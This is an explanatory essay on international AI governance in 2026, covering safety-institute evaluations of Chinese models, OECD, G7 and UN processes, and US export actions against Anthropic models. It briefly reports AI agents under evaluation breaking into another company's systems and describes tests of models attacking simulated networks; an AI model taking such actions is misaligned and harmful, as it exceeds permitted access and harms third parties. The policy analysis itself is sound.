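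The guidance is voluntary, but technical advice can become a norm if regulators or customers demand it. It builds mainly on a draft by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, and NIST had already pointed out that the members' consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and companies will need some way to show that theirs are. The Network does not set standards, but standard-setters could end up using much of its text.

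### CAISI and the Chinese models

The American institute has the most openly political mandate. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI the usual work of a safety institute, testing AI for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also examines "adversary" systems for hidden back doors and foreign influence, tracks international competition in AI, and helps companies write voluntary standards.

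CAISI's last task is to represent American interests abroad. It must "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work with NIST to ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards. These are aims for a negotiator, since no measurement can show that a foreign law is unnecessary. That depends on what the foreign country wants to prevent.

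The choice of models to test is also political. When NIST reported CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, it explained that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. That November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but less capable than the leading American models.

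A test run for political reasons can still be accurate. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026), published on 1 May, compares DeepSeek's new model with American ones on nine benchmarks in five subjects and gives enough detail for readers to judge the work.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
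| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
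| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine these scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on easier ones. CAISI estimated abilities for 35 models from 16 benchmarks and converted them to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI then plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date and concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, level with the older GPT-5.

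DeepSeek's technical report had already given a different result. On its benchmarks, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The table helps explain the disagreement. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and fell far behind GPT-5.5 on only three. CAISI built two of those three itself and keeps the questions of one, PortBench, private.

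The lag also depends on how CAISI weighted the subjects, and other weightings would be equally defensible. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, so one hacking benchmark counted for as much as three mathematics competitions together. It also had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

Still, most of CAISI's choices look sound, including its use of hard, private questions. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It reported that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that an agency interested only in promoting American products might have left out. The eight-month lag also falls within the three to 12 months that other researchers give for openly downloadable models.

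### A joint test of Kimi K3

Two members of the Network have since compared models together outside its programme. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

The first test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

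In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without human help once given a foothold. The simulation had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

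The two institutes accurately found Kimi K3's abilities "significantly below" those of the American models, but this finding is a poor guide to danger. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off, to see the most the models could do, but the public versions have safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from the weaker model, especially once it is free to download and nobody can monitor its use. To work out which model adds more risk, someone would have to carry out an assessment that combines the test scores with evidence on safeguards, attackers and defences.

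### What companies allow

Once a model's weights are public, testers can run it whenever they like. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 on rented processors. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the institutes tested it, and they could run only some of their hacking tests because of the way it was hosted. They estimated its overall ability from a single benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for the other models.

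The public can pay to use closed models, but only the developer can switch off the safeguards or provide a version before release. CAISI's mandate therefore relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and the US executive order of June 2026 on access before release also describes its framework as voluntary. A company that dislikes how an institute uses its access can refuse to renew it.

Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to sign an agreement if they expected an institute to share the results with other institutes. Governments also have reasons to withhold information, because a test of hacking ability may bear on national security and details of a model's design could help a competitor. Adan and colleagues thought institutes could freely share their software, their definitions of an AI incident and their views on which models to test. The Network's joint work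 has stayed close to that list. It relied heavily on open models and concealed the names of the closed ones it included.

It also affects what the public learns. The assessment of Kimi K3 named the Chinese model and gave its results in detail, but reported the American results as averages of unnamed models. That may be a condition of access or caution about advertising which model is best at hacking. Either way, an expert writing for the Safety Report or the UN Panel cannot check the averages or compare companies.

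Some secrecy would be justified even if companies had no say in what institutes publish. Canada's institute argued in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department (ISED), that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust a result, except for material that could help an attacker, such as working jailbreaks or test questions about biological weapons. Once test questions are published, later models can also be trained on them. An institute can give these reasons openly, but readers may not know about a confidentiality clause in an agreement, and then they cannot tell whether the institute left out a result to protect the public or the company.

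### A regulator inside the Network

The EU AI Office depends less on companies' goodwill. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand access to such a model, including its source code, to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. Yet the Office also works in the Network as a technical partner. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests.

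*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the EU AI Office as also overseeing the work of European standards bodies on technical standards for the AI Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a possible large-scale risk, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. In the EU, one office is therefore involved in assessment, testing, standards and enforcement.

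This arrangement has an advantage over the international system because the people who find a problem work for an institution that can act on it. But companies may be more guarded with the Office's technical staff if anything they reveal could become evidence against them. The Office's partners in the Network face a similar problem, because CAISI shares methods with the Office but has orders to resist burdensome foreign rules. This may be another reason the members have found it easiest to agree on how to mark a test.

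### Trend reports and research agendas

The British and Singaporean institutes have moved towards assessment. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the source of the figure on virus protocols, describes where AI is heading. Unlike the Safety Report, whose secretariat the Institute helps to run, it relies mainly on two years of the Institute's own tests. Some of these were on models that companies let the Institute see in confidence. The report is useful because it gives outsiders an overview they would not otherwise have, but they can't check most of it.

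Singapore's institute publishes *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which gives the results of an international meeting of scientists. Casper and Mindermann led the writing with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in a personal capacity. They included staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office, and employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. China has no seat in the Network, so the meeting brings in people whom the joint tests leave out. Four of the seven members of the meeting's secretariat are Singaporean officials. Bengio sits on the steering committee, so this is the third international report he has a part in.

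The document calls itself a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Much of it fits that description, such as its calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for ways to make open models safer. But its list of priorities is also a recommendation to research funders. Casper and Mindermann go further, writing that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure a person can interrupt it. These principles would become norms if a government copied them into a code of practice.

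A government body may properly fund research and publish principles, but this causes a problem for the division of labour when readers mistake the principles for test results. That mistake is a little easier to make in Singapore's case, because several of the officials who ran the Network's joint tests also organised the Consensus.

### Which thresholds belong to a tester?

Every test requires decisions that resemble policy choices but are part of testing. In the third joint exercise, the testers had to decide when an agent should give up, what counted as a failure, and whether to discard tasks with broken software. NAAIMES gives the example of a company that wants to test a hiring tool. Such a tool can reject fewer strong candidates if it lets more weak ones through, so the evaluator needs to know which mistake the company minds more before choosing a measure.

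The score that triggers further tests is also for testers to choose. If a model solves half of a set of easy hacking puzzles, it makes sense to try it on a simulated network. A mistake wastes some time and computing power, and testers are the right people to judge whether the extra test is worth that risk.

It is unclear whether the institutes should help decide what level of danger should stop a release. In a 2024 commentary, Adan and colleagues called acceptable risk a question of values best left outside the Network, but they also hoped that the institutes would develop shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds". The Singapore Consensus is similarly ambiguous, since it lists "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" among its research priorities, though research alone cannot set them.

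The French institute's advice to evaluators with few resources suggests a workable division of labour. As UK AISI summarises it, evaluators should first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. The decision-maker could then set the threshold before the test, and the tester would report whether the model crossed it. This would also protect testers from pressure to adjust the threshold after a popular model fails.

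Nobody had set a threshold for Kimi K3. Four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported that it could sometimes take over a small network by itself. They did not say whether the release should go ahead. They were right to leave that judgement to others, but no international body had the authority to make it.

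## Do the OECD, the G7 and the UN keep to setting norms?

Governments would have to set any limit on what a model like Kimi K3 may do before its release. The OECD, the G7 and the UN are the obvious places to agree on one, but governments have not done so in any of them. They have used the OECD and the G7 to agree on broad principles, and the UN mainly to exchange views. The OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, have also moved into measurement and testing methods, which a layered scheme would leave to others.

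### What governments have agreed

The OECD's AI principles, which members revised in 2024, consist of five principles for the people who build and run AI and five recommendations to governments. The safety principle is that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks. Each government or company has to decide what is reasonable, so the principle gives testers no threshold. The OECD's founding convention allows members to adopt binding decisions, but for AI they chose a recommendation, which creates a political expectation but no legal duty.

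The OECD's principles have had most of their effect because others have copied from them. Lawmakers in many countries have borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system, which becomes binding once it is in a statute. In its written submission to the Global Dialogue, the OECD (2026) offered this definition and its description of an AI system's life cycle as a common reference for all UN members.

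The Hiroshima code of conduct is more specific. It lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as having staff and outsiders test a model and publishing what it can and cannot do. Since 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The OECD counted 25 reports in the first round and concluded that reporting had improved coordination between teams, let companies compare themselves with international standards and made their internal communication about AI clearer. Some companies also said that reporting had helped them with clients and investors. These are mostly benefits to the companies and do not show that their models became safer.

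The OECD streamlined the reporting framework after comments from users, and the updated version came out alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that it draws on additional sources of data, and that efforts are under way to spread the use of the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. A simpler form may attract more companies, but each report is still a company's account of itself. Safety institutes could compare some of these accounts with their own test results, but the Hiroshima Process does not assign them this task.

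The G7 leaders met at Évian a month later and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima Process. Their clearest commitments on AI concerned children. They wanted developers to build in safety from the start and adapt AI systems to a user's age, for example by changing how a chatbot talks to a child. They also promised coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a shared framework in place of separate national rules. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce were among the guests.

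The code can continue despite the leaders' silence, because the OECD runs the reporting framework and companies can still use it. Each G7 presidency picks its own themes, so giving the work to an organisation with permanent staff has a practical advantage. But a voluntary code works largely through reputation, and companies gain less credit for following one that heads of government no longer mention.

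The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Governments that ratify the convention must have procedures to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

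The convention has large exceptions. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to national security. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each government can choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector. It also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, so it would rarely apply to a company testing an unreleased model. Still, unlike the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code, it provides for a conference of the parties, which can consider amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty.

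| Text | Who agreed it | Who is meant to follow it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles, 2019 | OECD members, later joined by other governments | Governments, and people who build or run AI | None |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | G7 governments | Developers of advanced AI | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Council members, the EU and 11 other states | Governments that ratify it | Binding on those governments |
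| Évian declarations, 2026 | G7 leaders | G7 governments and, indirectly, companies | None |

### A forum for discussion

The Global Dialogue's mandate gives it no power to adopt anything. The UN General Assembly created it in paragraph 4 of a 2025 resolution, as a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions. Governments are to discuss AI with the aim of meeting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and narrowing the digital gap between and within countries. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of seven subjects listed under that aim. The others are capacity gaps, AI's wider implications for society, the compatibility of different countries' rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open software, data and models.

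Paragraph 5 sets the programme as a segment for senior officials, a presentation of the UN Panel's annual report and thematic discussions. Paragraph 6 sets the locations of the first two sessions. Under paragraph 7, the two co-chairs, both ambassadors, choose the main topics and draft the summary. The Assembly did not require governments to approve that summary, so it is the co-chairs' own account and commits nobody else.

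Only paragraph 8 provides for something closer to norm-setting. It requires the co-chairs of the second session, in 2027, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the UN Panel and the Dialogue.

Earlier drafts were more ambitious. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, traces the changes to the paragraph. The draft of 24 June 2025 provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which divided the negotiators. By 17 July they had replaced it with intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration. In the final text of 26 August, they changed the negotiations to consultations and dropped the declaration,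 keeping only the common understandings that it was supposed to contain.

Governments would have had to agree on the exact wording of a declaration or resolution of this kind, even though neither would have been a treaty, and the drafting would have shown which of them objected to what. "Common understandings" could be a carefully negotiated page or a loose list of themes. The Assembly left that choice to the co-chairs and whichever governments attend the consultations.

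The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Participants in a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise believed the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more, whereas the UN Panel's members have three-year terms. The resolution is less clear, because it provides for an annual meeting that alternates between Geneva and New York but names occasions only for 2026 and 2027. Under paragraph 12, the General Assembly may decide during the Compact's review whether both bodies continue. A government that dislikes the Dialogue could therefore try to end it a few months after the second session, before anyone has had much time to act on the common understandings.

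### What Geneva produced

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue's first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is 30 fewer than the UN's membership but far more than attended any earlier intergovernmental forum on AI outside the UN. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

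Secretary-General Guterres called for norms in his opening speech, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies. They should have child-specific safety tests and independent oversight in place before they release a system that children can access. Their systems should never produce sexual images of children. When a child shows signs of distress, the system should stop and connect the child to a person who can help.

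One of the co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had just described a more modest aim to the same audience. He said the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", to find areas of agreement and to prepare for later cooperation. His description fits the mandate better. Guterres could propose a pledge, but the session had no procedure for governments to adopt it.

The co-chairs published their summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

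- AI could do much for development, provided that people weigh the opportunities against the risks and that countries build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
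- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

A government could accept all four areas of convergence without changing any law or policy. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil society groups asked for the summary to include red lines, among them bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of the four areas includes a prohibition. The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes.

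### Capacity or safety first?

The disagreement over priorities was visible before the Geneva meeting. The United Nations (2026) collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored well.

The rankings come from people who chose to write in, so they are not a representative poll of world opinion. They still help explain why a meeting of governments produced more on computing power and skills than on dangerous models. A finance or science minister from a country with no advanced AI company can do little about how companies in California or Hangzhou train their models, but can ask for cheaper access to computing power.

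Capacity and safety also overlap more than the rankings suggest. Developing countries need help with evaluating AI, reporting incidents and setting standards for what their governments buy, according to the ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Urvashi Aneja, who founded a research studio in Goa, told the meeting that a lack of capacity for oversight was among the least discussed divides in AI. Giving a government the staff and computers to test a chatbot in its own languages, for example, improves both capacity and safety.

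Human rights were harder to agree on. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the statements delivered in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI that respects international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye also left out human rights, so the division was not simply between rich democracies and everyone else.

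The same scholars thought that commitments were most likely on universal access to AI and the capacity to govern it. They found very little in the statements about where governments might prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. If they are right, the common understandings of 2027 will probably deal with access, and governments will have to agree on limits for dangerous models elsewhere.

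The United States had voted against the UN Panel but still sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU's representative wanted governments to start from impartial science they can all trust, and cautioned them against competing to have the weakest rules. Participants in the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model with public weights.

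### The missing negotiating body

The Global Dialogue is not yet a counterpart to the UN climate convention. States that joined the convention accepted a common objective and duties to report, and gave their annual conference the power to adopt further agreements. The Dialogue has no parties, no objective against which scientists could measure progress and no power to adopt a text. It also lacks a body like SBSTA, where delegates question the scientists who wrote an assessment and draft conclusions based on it. At the Dialogue, the UN Panel's co-chairs present their report and the discussion then moves on to the themes.

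The Second World Climate Conference, an earlier event in climate policy, is a closer match. Ministers and scientists met in Geneva in the autumn of 1990, shortly after the IPCC had finished its first assessment. The conference could not make law either, but the ministers called for negotiations on a climate convention. That December the UN General Assembly set up a committee of governments to negotiate what became the UNFCCC.

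AI governance has had a scientific report and a meeting in Geneva, but no resolution creating a negotiating committee. The closest equivalent is the 2027 consultations, which could recommend negotiations, although their mandate doesn't require them to consider it.

A body of 193 governments might be poorly suited to setting norms for AI. The main difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that the wide membership that makes the UN legitimate also makes substantive agreement harder. A treaty would take years, and its technical terms could be out of date before it came into force. Governments could instead agree rules in small groups and use the Dialogue to spread them, which is close to what Kerry and colleagues favour.

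But the small groups have not agreed on binding rules either. The G7 has had a code of conduct since 2023, but it has not made the code compulsory and did not mention it at Évian. The lack of a UN negotiating body would matter less if a smaller body were negotiating binding rules.

On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs of the second session, which takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Compact's review follows in September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned before the first session, in Geneva, against two days of scripted national statements and recommended using the months between the two sessions to work on areas of agreement. About five of those ten months have passed, and governments spent two of them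 waiting for the summary and another waiting for the new co-chairs.

### Measurement at the OECD

The OECD produces far more data than norms. Besides its AI principles, it maintains a database of more than 2,200 AI policies from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations, with entries checked by the governments concerned. It also runs a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools for making AI trustworthy, publishes live figures on AI investment and research, and hosts the Global Partnership on AI, which includes 46 member countries, the EU and more than 500 experts.

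The OECD also assesses AI. In June 2025 it published its AI capability indicators, which compare AI with human abilities in nine areas, including language, problem-solving, vision and handling objects. Each area has a five-level scale, with human-equivalent performance at the top. Experts place current AI on the scale by judging published evidence, so the OECD does not test models itself. In the first version, they rated AI no higher than the third level in any area.

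The Safety Report and the UN Panel also describe what AI can do, so the indicators partly repeat their work. But the Safety Report is for readers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, while the indicators' scale, which is based on human abilities, is better suited to an education ministry deciding which skills are still worth teaching. The indicators lag behind the technology, however. The first ratings reflected systems from late 2024, which are a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026.

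Incident monitoring more plausibly fills a gap. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, such as a self-driving car's software failing on an empty road, is a hazard. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find and sort both kinds of event in news reports from around the world.

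Neither the UN Panel nor the Network collects this kind of information. The Network's joint exercises have taken place under controlled conditions, which cannot reveal everything that goes wrong once millions of people use a model. The monitor fills only part of this gap because it relies on news reports, and journalists miss most small failures and anything a company keeps quiet. A rise in its count may reflect more accidents or more press coverage. Companies could supply better data by reporting incidents directly, and the OECD has written a common format for doing so.

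The definition of an AI incident is a norm, because it determines which events governments count. The IPCC wrote the methods for counting emissions, and negotiators adopted them. For AI incidents, one organisation, the OECD, convenes the governments that set policy, writes the definition and collects the data. This helps in practice, because staff who sort thousands of events soon learn where a definition is unclear. It also means that countries outside the OECD, where many of the harms will occur, had little say in what counts as an incident.

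The OECD is also preparing an AI Policy Toolkit to help governments see how closely they follow its principles. The OECD calls the toolkit's guidance "non-prescriptive", the word the General Assembly used for the UN Panel's reports. The word has a weaker meaning here, because the OECD lets governments choose how to follow the principles but assumes that they should.

In its submission, the OECD asked the Global Dialogue to avoid duplication and build on existing definitions, data and frameworks. This is sensible, since a second definition of an AI incident would make it harder to compare countries. It also benefits the OECD, which produced most of the definitions and frameworks it listed. Under this plan, the UN would mainly bring them to a wider audience. Governments that had no part in writing them may want to change a few first, and the Dialogue would be a reasonable place to discuss those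 changes.

### Testing standards at the ITU

The ITU has 194 member states and has coordinated international communications since 1865. It mainly sets technical standards, which is a form of norm-setting, and has now extended this work to AI testing. One of its standards groups, which normally deals with multimedia, is working on benchmarks. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, a workshop on testing at the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva built on this work. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity.

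The subject is similar to that of the Network's guidance on automated evaluations, which came out the same month. The main difference is that the Network has ten members and excludes China, while almost every country belongs to the ITU. A government in Africa or Central Asia that wants a say in how to test AI can get one at the ITU.

The Network and the ITU could end up with incompatible methods. The Network's pilot showed that differences in software alone can move a model's score by several points. Separate groups of countries working from separate standards could produce larger gaps, and each side could then dismiss the other's results. Participants in the July meeting thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. The Network and the ITU could reduce this risk cheaply by running one benchmark under both sets of instructions and publishing the difference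 in results.

Other parts of the ITU's work duplicate the UN's more plainly. It held its own AI Governance Dialogue for ministers, companies and civil society in July 2025, a year before the General Assembly's and in the same city. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises the discussions. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reprints this summary under the title "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" and suggests it as an input to the UN's Dialogue. The ITU then also coordinated the preparations for that Dialogue.

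In July 2026 it also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state, leaders of UN agencies and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reports that at its first meeting the commission called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI. These themes are nearly the same as those of the Dialogue, which had finished the day before. The commission's advantage is that its members include people who decide where to build data centres. It also gives a few companies a closer relationship with heads of state than the hundreds of other organisations in the Dialogue can expect.

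### China's organisation and an American rival

China is building its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where the organization will probably have its headquarters.

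Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation. They present China as a partner that, unlike the exclusive clubs of the West, will help other countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap". When they first proposed the organisation, they also spoke of bringing countries' rules and technical standards closer together. If it does all this, it will both provide development aid and set norms, and its work on standards may extend to testing methods.

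The organisation may not do much for some time. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting where speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and that few signatories had sent high-level figures. The speakers saw the launch as more of a display than a set of commitments. They also suggested that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy, which would explain why governments might join without expecting much from the organisation.

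The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. After a summit in Washington in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Many of the signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American models.

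Both groups offer benefits that the UN's Global Dialogue cannot, such as chips, models or investment, and governments tend to favour forums that offer them such benefits. A country that depends on one of the two powers for its AI will find it harder to support limits that its supplier opposes. Participants in the July meeting worried that the two groups together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. The Global Dialogue is the only one of the three in which both powers take part.

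## Who assessed, tested and decided in two events of 2026?

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all users. A month later OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had broken into another company's systems. Under a layered scheme, testers would have measured the danger in each case, a scientific panel would have weighed the measurements, and governments would have applied a rule they had already agreed. In the first case, the Commerce Department seems to have made the whole decision itself. The second case was closer to the layered scheme, although no safety institute led the investigation and governments had no common rule to apply.

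### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which deals mainly with hacking. He gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". These were the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.

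They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners received it early.

| Body | Designing the tests and the framework | Deciding which models are covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead | Its director decides |
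| CISA | Joint lead | Consultative role |
| Treasury | Joint lead | No stated role |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Consultative role | Consultative role |
| NIST | Consultative role | No stated role |
| CAISI | Not named | Not named |

CAISI is part of NIST and may contribute through it, but the order doesn't require this. The choice of lead agency matters abroad because CAISI is the American member of the Network and publishes many of its own results. If the NSA runs classified tests instead, foreign institutes cannot repeat them and the UN Panel cannot cite them. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

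*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release testing. But a month earlier, CAISI had agreed to test three companies' models before release, so that description fits the security agencies better than the government as a whole.

The NSA's threshold would only trigger closer examination of a model, not a ban. Trump also stated that nothing in the section on AI models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer has a narrow legal effect because departments can still use powers they have under other laws.

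### Nineteen days offline

The Commerce Department did so ten days later, on 12 June, when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The government can send such a letter without first making a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter, which covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

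American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

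The evidence behind the letter is still unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the letter and that Anthropic described it as citing "national security authorities". Thomas and colleagues mention the concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse advanced models. That would be a serious reason for control, but the letter also covered citizens of allied countries.

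No published test result is known to have prompted the letter. Officials may have had classified results, and they would have had good reason to keep some of them secret, since details of what a model can attack could help an attacker. Other officials could still have reviewed the decision in private. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The bureau may still have consulted CAISI, since both belong to the same department, but the NSA and CISA, which Trump had just put in charge of testing, apparently had no formal part in the decision.

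The legal basis was also new. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick extended laws on transferring sensitive technology to cover merely using a model. A person who types questions into Fable 5 never receives its weights, so it is debatable whether they have received the technology.

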